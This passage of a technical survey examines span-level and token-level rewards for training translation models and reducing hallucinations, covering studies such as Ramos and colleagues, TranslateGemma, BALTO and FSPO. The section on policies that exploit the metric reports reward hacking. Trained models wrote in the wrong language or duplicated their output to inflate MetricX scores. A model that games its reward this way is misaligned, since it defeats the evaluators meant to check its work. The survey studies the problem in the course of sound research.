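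Ramos and colleagues credit the custom map's gradual transitions between severity levels. From correct to critical, its values fall by 4, 2 and 1, while those of the MQM map fall by 1, 4 and 20. The reversed custom map weakens this explanation because its values fall just as gradually, by 1, 2 and 4, yet it brought no gain in COMET22.

The size of the rewards may explain more. The three maps that deduct one or two points for a minor error had little effect, the one that deducts four helped, and the one that deducts 20 did serious damage. Minor errors are probably the most common kind here, since they outnumbered major ones by roughly four to one or more in the machine translations in Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German data. A small deduction for them may be too weak relative to the KL penalty. Rewards of up to 25 per token, however, can overwhelm the KL penalty and are hard for a value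 model to predict. Multiplying the MQM map by four, or rescaling all five maps to the same variance, would test this explanation.

The positive constant could also help explain these results. It could have helped the custom map by discouraging translations that stop too early, and hurt reversed MQM by encouraging padding. BLEU penalizes both very short and padded translations, so the custom map's higher BLEU score makes it less likely that its translations changed much in length. Padding could explain the low score for reversed MQM, but unstable training could explain it equally well, and the paper's tables do not give translation lengths.

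The paper reports one result for each map, in one language direction, and the custom map's scores also appear in the main comparison. If the team used those scores to choose the map, the scores slightly overstate its advantage. In the same setting, token-level REINFORCE scored 86.24 on COMET22, compared with 87.17 for PPO. This gap is consistent with an all-positive map needing a good baseline, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

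### Errors that leave no span

Rewards for words in the translation cannot directly penalize words that are missing from it. Freitag and colleagues' translators mark an omission in the source text, but xCOMET labels only the tokens of the translation. If the policy writes "The doctor has prescribed a new drug" and leaves out the back pain, xCOMET may have nothing to mark. The MQM map then gives the translation 0, the same as a complete one. The reversed custom map gives it −7, which is better than the −10 for the complete ten-word translation. The custom map gives it 56 instead of 80, so the constant that encourages padding also somewhat discourages omissions.

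Human annotators run into the same limit. Those in Kreutzer and colleagues' study could not mark missing words or wrong word order, and asked for a way to do so. For omissions, *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of marked translations into Sinitic languages, has annotators insert the missing text into a corrected version and then highlight it. That works for a dataset, but a reward function still has no token to penalize. A score for the whole sentence can still fall when content is missing, which is one reason to combine it with span rewards, as Google did in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*.

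## Do error-span rewards produce better translations?

Error-span rewards appear to produce better translations when judged by automatic metrics. Ramos and colleagues trained three translation models, and all three scored higher with span rewards than with sentence-level rewards. Professional translators saw no clear difference in one test and a small improvement in another. Google later used span rewards to train TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models, but has not published a test of how much they contribute.

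### Span rewards compared with sentence rewards

The three models differ in design. NLLB does nothing but translate, TowerInstruct (7 billion parameters) is a language model specialized for translation, and Gemma 2 (9 billion) is a general chat model from Google. Ramos and colleagues fine-tuned each one on human translations and then used PPO with several rewards:

- xCOMET's overall score for the translation;
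- the severity values of xCOMET's error spans, averaged into one score for the translation;
- the same kind of severity values, given to each token separately (the span reward);
- BLEU, given either as one score or as partial scores at each token.

They also tried CPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse translations. They built these pairs by sampling 16 translations of each source and comparing them with xCOMET. The table gives COMET22 scores for English to German on WMT24, a test set from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation.

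| Training | NLLB | Tower | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30 | 71.80 | 54.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.20 | 72.18 | 69.86 |
| CPO | 64.70 | 70.65 | 69.22 |
| PPO, BLEU as one score | 65.50 | 72.26 | 69.96 |
| PPO, BLEU at each token | 65.49 | 72.22 | 70.02 |
| PPO, xCOMET's overall score | 65.50 | 72.73 | 70.82 |
| PPO, severities averaged | 65.40 | 72.41 | 70.39 |
| PPO, span rewards | 66.43 | 74.66 | 71.12 |

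Models trained with span rewards score higher on COMET22 than models trained with xCOMET's overall score as the reward, by 0.9 points for NLLB, 1.9 for Tower and 0.3 for Gemma 2. Span rewards also give the highest BLEU score with every model. The COMET22 differences are statistically significant at the 95% level, but the paper reports only one result per setting.

On four older test sets, which the team used only for NLLB, span rewards score 0.2 to 1.1 COMET22 points higher than rewards from xCOMET's overall score. The paper says span rewards beat supervised fine-tuning on every learned metric in all four directions, but its results contain one exception. From French to English, the xCOMET score was 95.27 with span rewards and 95.34 after supervised fine-tuning, even though xCOMET supplied the rewards.

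CPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning with all three models, and it left Tower worse than before any training. It is a weak baseline, so its results are little evidence of how span rewards compare with a well-tuned preference method.

### Where the gain might come from

Splitting BLEU into token rewards changed the COMET22 score by less than 0.2 points in all seven comparisons, including those on the older test sets, so more frequent feedback alone does not explain the gain from span rewards. The gain must come from the information xCOMET's error marks add, or from some other difference between the training runs.

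The run with averaged severities is the closest control because it uses the same evaluator and the same kind of marks. Span rewards beat it by 0.7 to 2.3 points on WMT24. However, averaging also shrinks the reward. In the earlier example about a doctor's prescription, the mistranslation "high fever" lowers the total under the custom severity map from 80 to 68, but lowers the average only from 8 to 6.8. The penalty is therefore ten times as large under span rewards, and it would be 50 times as large in a 50-word translation.

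As in the chat experiments, a shared KL coefficient would then restrain the policy less if its rewards are denser. The paper does not list the coefficient, and the team clipped the two kinds of reward differently, so the real imbalance may be smaller. Multiplying the averaged reward by the translation's length would give a fairer control.

### A strange fall in chrF

With NLLB and span rewards, chrF fell sharply on both English-French test sets, while BLEU did not fall. The two metrics usually rise and fall together because both measure overlap with a human translation, though chrF compares short sequences of characters instead of words.

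| Direction | Training | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | Supervised | 45.63 | 67.59 |
| | Span rewards | 46.58 | 60.07 |
| French to English | Supervised | 48.65 | 67.69 |
| | Span rewards | 49.06 | 61.17 |

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the policy may have improved features of whole tokens while making individual characters less accurate. This explanation does not fit well with the other results, since chrF barely changed on the older English-German tests and rose with all three models on WMT24.

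The comparison of severity maps makes the explanation even less likely. With the standard MQM weights, BLEU and COMET22 were almost the same as after supervised fine-tuning, yet chrF was 60.67. With the reversed MQM map, BLEU fell by four points, and chrF was still 59.74. A chrF drop of about seven or eight points that hardly depends on translation quality looks more like an inconsistency in how the team calculated chrF for these runs. Rescoring the saved translations would settle the question.

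### What professional translators thought

Two professional translators, both native speakers of German, scored 200 English-to-German translations from each version of NLLB on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the COMET22 score on the full WMT18 test set.

| Source of the translation | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 59.5 | 53.2 | 87.02 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.5 | 54.2 | 87.18 |
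| xCOMET's overall score | 66.8 | 57.6 | 87.18 |
| Span rewards | 66.9 | 56.1 | 88.27 |
| Human translation | 76.0 | 60.0 | |

On COMET22, training with span rewards brought a gain of 1.1 points over supervised fine-tuning, while training with xCOMET's overall score brought none. The translators rated both methods about two or three points above supervised fine-tuning on average, with no advantage for span rewards. These differences may be partly due to chance, but their ratings don't support the advantage that span rewards had on COMET22.

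The second test used Tower and longer texts from WMT24, with 50 sources in each of four length bands. Span rewards scored 82.6, 2.3 points above xCOMET's overall score. They scored higher in every band, and the gap was clearest for long sources.

Reward decay could explain this pattern. With the discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end of a translation has a weight of 0.74 for a token 30 places earlier but only 0.13 for one 200 places earlier, before any reduction from $\lambda$. This assumes that the sentence-level runs computed an advantage for each token, as PPO implementations normally do. But the two human tests also used different models, and Tower had the largest COMET22 gain of the three. Testing NLLB on the long texts would show whether length or the model made the difference.

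### Span rewards in TranslateGemma

Google released TranslateGemma in January 2026, in versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the team first fine-tuned Gemma 3 on human translations and on synthetic ones from Gemini. For the synthetic data, Gemini wrote 128 translations of each source text, and the team selected the best with MetricX, Google's learned metric. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a combination of five rewards.

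Three of them score the whole response. MetricX scores it without comparing it to a human translation, chrF compares it to the synthetic translation, and a general reward model scores abilities such as reasoning and following instructions. The other two mark spans. One is an AutoMQM evaluator, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that the team fine-tuned on professional translators' MQM marks. The other is a prompted model that marks phrases a native speaker would not have written, unless the source text is just as unnatural.

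The program combines the rewards in four steps:

1. It turns the whole-response rewards into an advantage $A_i$ for translation $i$ and gives that value to every token.
2. It turns the marked spans into a separate advantage $a_{i,t}$ for each token. For AutoMQM, it uses the standard MQM weights.
3. It adds the two together.
4. It normalizes the sums over the training batch.

With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the batch mean and standard deviation, the usual form of this normalization gives

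$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{A_i + a_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the translation with "high fever" has a whole-response advantage of 1, and AutoMQM marks those two words as a major error, adding −5 to each. The eight correct words stay at 1, and the two wrong ones drop to −4. Normalizing with a batch mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 gives final advantages of 0.75 and −1.75, so training encourages most of the sentence while discouraging the mistake.

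This design may avoid the problem Ramos and colleagues had with the standard MQM weights, which brought no improvement when used as the only reward. Those weights score a correct word 0, so they never give a positive reward. In TranslateGemma, marked errors lower the batch mean, and subtracting that mean gives unmarked words a small positive value. The whole-response rewards also provide a signal when the evaluator marks no errors. Google does not compare different severity maps, so this explanation remains a guess.

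### Did TranslateGemma improve?

On WMT24++, which covers 55 language pairs, the average MetricX error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09 for the 27-billion-parameter model, from 4.86 to 3.60 for the 12-billion-parameter model, and from 6.97 to 5.32 for the smallest. But the team had also used MetricX to select training data and as a reward, so these scores probably overstate the improvement. The largest model's score on COMET22, which was not used as a reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4.

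Professional translators also marked errors in ten language pairs, using texts from the 2025 conference. Lower MQM scores are better.

| Language pair | Gemma 3, 27 billion | TranslateGemma, 27 billion | TranslateGemma, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
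| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The larger TranslateGemma beat Gemma 3 in seven language pairs and roughly matched it in the two with German as the target language. It did worse from Japanese to English. Google attributes this to mistranslated names and reports that other kinds of error became less common.

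The smaller TranslateGemma beats the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on both MetricX (3.60 against 4.04) and COMET22 (83.5 against 83.1), but the translators rated it worse in seven of the ten language pairs. For Serbian, it had a better MetricX score than Gemma 3 (2.68 against 3.75) but a worse human score (15.8 against 10.4). The human and automatic tests used different texts, which may explain some of the disagreement. Optimizing for MetricX cannot be the whole explanation, because COMET22 gives the same ranking.

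None of these results isolates the effect of the span rewards. Google compares the trained model with Gemma 3 before either stage of training, and reports no run without the span rewards and no scores for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone. The technical report shows that a large developer found span rewards practical enough to use, but not that they made the translations better.

### How accurate are the error detectors?

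In *Beyond Prompts*, professional linguists marked errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. The paper then checked how well other experts and automatic evaluators matched the linguists' marks. It counted an error as found when a mark overlapped it, even if the boundaries differed.

| Evaluator | Errors found | Marks that match an error | F1 | Severe errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET, 10.7 billion parameters | 18.3% | 36.4% | 24.3 | 33.5% |
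| Another expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with two examples | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7 | 74.7% |
| Three language models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1 | 82.0% |

The larger xCOMET model missed two thirds of the severe errors, and Ramos and colleagues trained their policies with the smaller one. A missed error gets the same reward as a correct word, so it slows learning without pushing the policy toward that mistake. False marks are more harmful because they penalize good words. Most of xCOMET's marks matched no error, but the same was true of the second expert's marks, so many may be matters of opinion.

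Better detectors are now cheap enough to consider for training. A combination of three models costs about $1,720 per 10,000 translations. Gemini 3 Flash alone costs about $20 and reaches an F1 score of 43.4, close to an expert's. These evaluators may be less reliable in other languages. From English to Chinese, the three-model combination scored only 16.1, though a second human annotator scored just 16.7.

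Human error marks are incomplete. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators at Google to review existing marks on news translations. When the translators reviewed their own marks, they added 30% more for Chinese-to-English translations and 41% more for English-to-German. A detector that marks one of these overlooked errors would lose points when scored against the original marks.

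Riley and colleagues also measured agreement character by character, which is stricter than counting overlaps. Two translators working separately had an F1 score of 0.31–0.35. When both sets of marks had been reviewed, the score rose to 0.36–0.39. The translators marked 2.7 times as many errors as the two automatic systems in the study.

The best guide to TranslateGemma's own detector is *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned the same Gemma 3 model on the same kind of MQM marks. Over three language pairs, its detector averaged a character-level F1 score of 0.195 without a human translation for comparison and 0.203 with one, the latter about the same as xCOMET's 0.205. Juraska and colleagues think the task depends heavily on the habits of individual annotators, which vary between years and languages. If so, training on more marks from many different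 annotators may not help much.

### When a policy learns to exploit the metric

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, to translate into many languages. The only reward was a score for each whole translation from MetricX, a learned metric. MetricX compared the translation only with its source, without taking the requested language into account.

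| | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX before training | 7.67% | 83 |
| MetricX reward only | 92.43% | 40 |
| Plus a check of the language | 3.96% | 79 |
| Plus a check that words match the source | 4.44% | 65 |
| Human translations | 0% | 62 |

A much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned to exploit the reward in another way, by writing every translation twice. MetricX can also score a translation against a human reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as the reference and rewarded the exact match.

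With both checks in place, the trained policy produced better translations than the original LLaMAX. People preferred its translations in 51% of English-to-Kannada comparisons, with 39% ties, and in 42% of Azerbaijani-to-Portuguese comparisons, with 34% ties.

The experiment also shows why a metric related to the reward is a poor way to evaluate the policy. With the language check but no word check, the policy scored better on MetricX (an error score of 4.38 against 5.27) but far worse on BLEU (12.88 against 19.71). Its translations were also much longer than the human ones, which suggests that BLEU was more accurate. xCOMET also gave this policy the higher score, 73.58 to 72.53, although it had no part in the reward. Two learned metrics can evidently share a weakness, so a gain on COMET22 after training with xCOMET is only partly independent evidence. Liu and colleagues also cite Pombal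 and colleagues, who found that using the same or related metrics to both choose and evaluate translations can badly distort the scores.

Marking spans does not remove such blind spots. xCOMET once gave 97.90 out of 100 to a Korean translation when the task was to translate into Chinese. Ramos and colleagues' policies probably did not exploit xCOMET this crudely, because their BLEU scores rose on WMT24 with all three models. TranslateGemma has some protection from its chrF reward, which would be very low for text in the wrong language. Subtler exploitation, such as choosing phrasings in which the detector tends to miss errors, would be much harder to notice.

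### Finer feedback without an error detector

Some methods rely less on a learned metric during training. For example, the loss from Zhang and colleagues uses human annotations instead. But these annotations cover a fixed set of translations, so they don't reflect changes in the mistakes the policy makes as it trains.

Ye and colleagues give a reasoning step a positive reward if it makes the human translation more probable under a frozen copy of the model. Their method requires a human translation for every source text, and it may give little reward to a good step toward a different but equally valid translation.

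In *MT-RewardTree*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) train a token-level reward model from preferences. At each point in a translation, they take the two most probable next tokens, complete the translation three times from each, and use the metric COMETKiwi to judge which token led to better results. Their best model picked the better token 66% of the time, compared with 57% for one trained on ordinary pairs of translations. They use the model to guide word choice during generation and to choose among finished translations, but have not trained a policy on its scores. Because its labels come from COMETKiwi, the model may also inherit that metric's weaknesses.

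## Can span rewards reduce unsupported claims in long answers?

Span rewards have reduced unsupported claims in several experiments. The most thorough comparison also shows that whole-response rewards can achieve most of the same reduction, and that the size of the reduction depends on how span scores are converted into advantages. These unsupported claims, which researchers usually call hallucinations, include statements that contradict a source document and statements that it does not mention. Like translation errors, they often consist of a few wrong words in otherwise correct text.

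### Few wrong words, many flawed answers

*BALTO* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) measured how much of a response is hallucinated, using eight Qwen3-8B responses to each question in FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions that the model has to answer from supplied documents. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated (median 1.87%). Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one response with a hallucination.

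A 500-token response with the average error rate has about 14 wrong tokens. If GRPO uses a reward of 1 for flawless responses and 0 for the rest, the other 486 tokens get the same negative advantage as the wrong ones. If all eight responses in a group contain a mistake, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them, even if one has a single wrong date and another is mostly invented. Groups with at least five flawed responses accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations.

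### Rewards for checked statements

Wu and colleagues' factuality model gave each sentence a score of +1 or −1. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, score individual statements instead, and use the policy itself as the judge. Their method, RLFH, has four steps:

1. The policy answers a question, splits its answer into sentences and lists the factual statements in each one.
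2. It compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia passages and labels it correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong.
3. It rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5.
4. A program finds the statement's words in the original sentence, using the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order. It places the reward on the token where the statement ends.

The reward for truthfulness is

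$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(\text{label})\, |g(\text{rating})|$$

where $f$ is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and $g$ turns the rating into a number. A false statement about something important therefore costs more than a false detail. Each sentence also earns a reward for informativeness, so that the policy cannot succeed by refusing to answer:

$$r_{\text{info}} = \beta \log\Big(\mu + \max\big(\epsilon, \textstyle\sum_i g(\text{rating}_i)\big)\Big)$$

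Here $\beta$ is a weight, and $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ set a minimum. The logarithm is applied to each sentence separately, so each further statement in the same sentence adds less reward. The formula therefore discourages crowded sentences more than long answers. For example, if $\mu = 0$ and $g$ returns the rating itself, two statements rated 5 give a reward of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ in one sentence and $2\log 5 \approx 3.2$ in two, before weighting.

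Wen and colleagues trained two models with PPO on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They also added up the same feedback and gave the total at the end of each sentence or of the whole response. This comparison isolates the effect of reward placement better than the one on QA-Feedback, where the reward models also differed. The table shows FactScore, the share of a response's statements that are correct, averaged over three test sets.

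| Where the reward arrives | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| End of the response | 0.651 | 0.647 |
| End of each sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| End of each statement | 0.668 | 0.686 |

More than half of the gain for each model came from placing the feedback more precisely. The test sets are small, with 256 HotpotQA questions and 191 from SQuADv2, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

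FactScore, as used here, does not penalize short answers, and the Qwen policy became more cautious. It answered 59% of biography requests, down from 73% before training, and its correct facts per biography fell from 20.9 to 17.5. The Llama result on HotpotQA is more encouraging because correct facts rose from 4.6 to 6.2 while incorrect ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

### Changing the sign of an advantage

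Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, apply factual checks to reasoning models trained with GRPO. Their method, FSPO, splits the reasoning into sentences and checks each one against the evidence with HHEM-2.1, a hallucination-detection model. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither, as with a sentence like "Wait". The response's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

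GRPO then computes the advantage $A_i$ of response $i$ in the usual way, and FSPO adjusts it for each token:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} |A_i| & \text{in a supported sentence} \\ -|A_i| & \text{in a contradicted sentence} \\ A_i & \text{in a neutral sentence} \end{cases}$$

If a response has an advantage of −0.8, its supported sentences get +0.8 and its contradicted and neutral ones keep −0.8. The check determines the direction of each sentence's update, but the advantage of the whole response determines the size. A response exactly at the group's average therefore gets no update, however obvious its mistakes are.

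After training on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematical ones, Qwen2.5-7B gave truthful answers to 58.4% of the questions in TruthfulQA, up from 38.2%. On HaluEval, where the model chooses the correct one of two answers, its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. FSPO stayed ahead of both ordinary GRPO and GRPO with the factuality scores included only in the response's reward throughout training. Its responses were about as long as GRPO's. These benchmarks test short answers and choices between answers, so they give little information about long answers.

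### Balanced advantages in BALTO

Li and colleagues penalize only the words that make a claim wrong. For each response, BALTO does the following:

1. An evaluator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts every claim that it can check, such as a name, number, date or causal relation.
2. It compares each claim with the reference document and decides whether the document supports it.
3. For an unsupported claim, it copies out the shortest piece of text that contains the error. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", this might be only "11.4%".
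4. A program finds that text in the response, first by exact match and then ignoring differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation. It converts the character positions into token positions.

This claim-to-token projection labels each token wrong, supported or neutral. Correct words around a wrong number count as neutral, as does text without a checkable claim. If the evaluator cannot isolate the error, the whole claim counts as wrong.

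Let $N^-$ be the number of wrong tokens and $N^+$ the number of supported ones. The advantages are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a wrong token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a supported token} \\ 0 & \text{for a neutral token} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has 2 wrong tokens and 20 supported ones, each wrong token gets −1 and each supported one gets $2/20 = 0.1$. The total is $2 \times (-1) + 20 \times 0.1 = 0$. With 40 supported tokens, each would get 0.05, and the total would still be zero.

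A response without errors gets zero everywhere, so BALTO never reinforces a flawless answer. Li and colleagues chose this design to avoid rewarding redundant but safe claims. If a response has errors and no supported tokens, only the penalties remain. BALTO samples eight responses per question and clips the updates as GRPO does, but each response's advantages do not depend on the other seven, so BALTO can learn from a group in which every response is flawed.

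### Why penalties shorten answers and bonuses pad them

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so when a penalty makes a wrong number less likely, something else becomes more likely. That may be the right number, but it may also be a vague phrase or the end of the answer. With penalties alone, nothing in the update favors stating facts, and the policy can make fewer mistakes by saying less.

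A fixed bonus for every supported token has the opposite effect. Supported tokens greatly outnumber wrong ones, so the update mainly encourages the policy to state more facts, including easy ones that add nothing to the answer. The table shows the total advantage for 2 wrong and 20 supported tokens, followed by Li and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval. A response counts as faithful if the evaluator finds no unsupported claim in it, and as informative if it has at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer.

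| Advantage of a supported token | Total in the example | Faithful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| 0.3 | +4 | 40.6% | 62.4% |
| 1 | +18 | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| $N^-/N^+$ | 0 | 92.5% | 57.9% |

The informativeness column fits the explanation, but the faithfulness column fits it less well. On this benchmark and one of the other two, the bonus of 0.3 led to lower faithfulness than the larger bonus of 1. Halving the balanced bonus lowered informativeness to 43.4%, and doubling it lowered faithfulness to 90.2%.

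FSPO resembles a fixed bonus because it always gives supported sentences a positive advantage. In the example, a response advantage of −0.8 would give the supported tokens a total of +16 and the wrong tokens −1.6. When Li and colleagues applied FSPO to claims on this benchmark, 59.4% of responses were faithful and 82.0% were informative, which is close to the result for a bonus of 1.

Whole-response rewards can also make answers too short. To prevent this, a baseline in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) combines factual accuracy with terms for detail and relevance, while *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) adds a reward for covering the information each question requires.

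### What the variance theorem assumes

Li and colleagues also prove that balanced advantages can make training updates less noisy. The theorem compares the sum of the token gradients, each multiplied by its advantage, for BALTO and for GRPO with a binary reward. It makes two assumptions about responses of a fixed length $T$:

- Every token's gradient has the same covariance matrix, and the covariance between two tokens' gradients is that matrix times a correlation coefficient.
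- The average correlation between pairs of tokens is not negative.

If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one token's gradient, then

$$V_{\text{GRPO}} \ge T\sigma^2, \qquad V_{\text{BALTO}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]\,\sigma^2$$

The second bound follows because the absolute values of BALTO's advantages add up to $2N^-$. In the worst case, all the token gradients vary together, which gives $(2N^-)^2$. BALTO is therefore guaranteed to have the lower variance when $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$. With exactly 2 wrong tokens, any response longer than 16 tokens meets this condition.

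The condition is harder to meet in longer answers, because the number of errors grows with length and the bound depends on the square of that number. If every response had 2.77% wrong tokens, the guarantee would hold only up to about 325 tokens. At the median of 1.87%, it would hold up to about 715. BALTO may still have lower variance beyond these lengths, but the theorem does not prove it.

The theorem also leaves out clipping and the division by length that both algorithms use. It covers only the variance among responses with the same reward and pattern of token labels. In training on RAGTruth, a set of tasks based on supplied documents, BALTO's gradients had an average norm of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the two versions of GRPO. This is consistent with the theorem, but giving most tokens an advantage near zero would shrink the gradients anyway.

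### How much did BALTO improve faithfulness?

Li and colleagues compared BALTO with FSPO and two rewards that score the whole response. One of these is 1 only for a flawless response, and the other is the share of claims that are supported. They used FinLLM-Eval, RAGTruth and ConFiQA. Passages in ConFiQA contradict well-known facts, and a faithful answer repeats what the passage states, even if it is false. The table gives the percentages of faithful and informative responses from Qwen3-8B.

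| Training | ConFiQA, faithful | Informative | RAGTruth, faithful | Informative | FinLLM-Eval, faithful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | – | 40.4 | – | 34.6 | – |
| GRPO, flawless or not | 92.8 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of supported claims | 94.5 | 95.2 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO | 94.8 | 97.3 | 73.1 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 | 96.2 | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |

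GRPO raised faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval by 57 points when the reward was the share of supported claims in a response. BALTO's gain was less than one point larger, but more of its responses were informative. On RAGTruth, BALTO scored 6.4 points higher than this version of GRPO in faithfulness and 2.7 points lower in informativeness. So whole-response rewards worked even though errors were sparse, at least with eight responses per question and a reward that distinguishes one mistake from many.

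Li and colleagues multiply the two percentages into a Q-Score. BALTO has the highest Q-Score of the trained models in every setting, but the untrained model sometimes scores higher. On FinLLM-Eval, untrained Qwen3-4B scores 57.1, compared with 37.3 after BALTO. This comparison is unfair to the trained model because the untrained model's informativeness is set at 100%. If the untrained model answered each question twice, the second answer would, barring ties, have fewer claims half of the time, so the model would score only 50% for informativeness. BALTO's informativeness of 57.9% for the larger model is therefore compatible with no loss of claims, while 42.1% for the smaller model suggests a moderate loss. The informativeness measure also counts claims without checking whether they answer the question.

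The same evaluator supplied the training signal and graded faithfulness, so the tests that do not use it deserve more weight. On ConFiQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy, measured by string matching against known answers, was 70.6% before training, 74.4% with the better version of GRPO and 80.2% with BALTO. On MT-RAG, which also tests answering from documents, overlap with human reference answers (ROUGE-L) was 23.6, 26.3 and 28.4, respectively. DeepSeek-V3.2, used as a separate judge, chose GRPO's responses over BALTO's only 37% of the time on both RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. However, when the trained model had 4 billion parameters, the judge chose GRPO's responses 58% of the time on FinLLM-Eval.

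### Does it matter which tokens get the penalty?

In Li and colleagues' ablations on FinLLM-Eval, penalizing each unsupported claim in full, instead of only its wrong words, reduced faithful responses from 92.5% to 82.4% and informative ones from 57.9% to 46.8%. This may be because the penalty then also falls on words that introduce a fact, such as "total revenue declined by", which the policy also needs for correct claims.

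Li and colleagues also added errors to the labels. Removing 20% of the wrong-token labels lowered the Q-Score from 53.6 to 48.7, and marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong lowered it to 33.2. They conclude that false alarms do more damage than missed errors. That may be true, but the test exaggerates the difference. In a response with 2 wrong and 20 supported tokens, the test removes 0.4 correct labels on average when it simulates missed errors, but adds 4 false ones when it simulates false alarms, twice the number of true ones.

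### Rewarding corrections with a model's internal signals

Checking every claim with a large evaluator is expensive, especially when there is no reference document and the evaluator has to search the web. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) replaces the evaluator during training with probes, small networks that read a language model's internal activations. These activations may indicate that a claim is doubtful even when the text sounds confident.

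They first had Gemma-3-12B write long answers about subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked about five million claims in these answers with web search, and found 65.5% supported and 22.9% unsupported. The researchers trained four probes on Gemini's verdicts, and use them as follows:

1. A localization probe finds the stretch of text that makes up each claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is hallucinated. At 0.7 or more, the system flags it.
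3. In a separate context, the policy decides whether to maintain, correct or retract the flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates the probability that this passage resolves the error. That probability is the main part of the reward.

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. Good retractions are easier to write than good corrections, so Prasad and colleagues cap the reward for retractions at 0.65 and adjust it to keep about 60% corrections and 40% retractions. The spans determine what the policy has to revise, but each revision, which averages about 180 tokens, receives a single score.

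The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained policy writing more accurate answers by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the policy was still writing it, which made the text that followed more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections fixing the original errors. These figures use the best of 32 candidate corrections for each claim, chosen with the probes. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

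The policy averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so making fewer claims does not explain its 10%. Gemini preferred the policy's answers over those of the original model 50.9% of the time, so their general quality was about the same. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1 claims, and in rare cases repeated corrections made the rest of the answer degenerate.

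In the answers with inserted corrections, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were real hallucinations, but the probes flagged only 56% of all hallucinations. Of the hallucinations they caught, the policy corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, leaving 42% unresolved.

### A span judge that scores the whole response

Span annotations can also improve a reward without becoming span rewards. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on RAGTruth's human span marks. It lists the hallucinated spans in a response, and GRPO then uses one score for the whole response:

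$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{writing reward} & \text{if the judge finds no hallucination} \\ -\dfrac{\text{length of hallucinated spans}}{\text{length of response}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response scores −0.02 if 2% of it is hallucinated and −0.20 if 20% is. A response with no hallucinations scores at least 1, as long as its writing reward is not negative. The reward therefore depends mostly on whether any of the text is hallucinated, and only slightly on how much.

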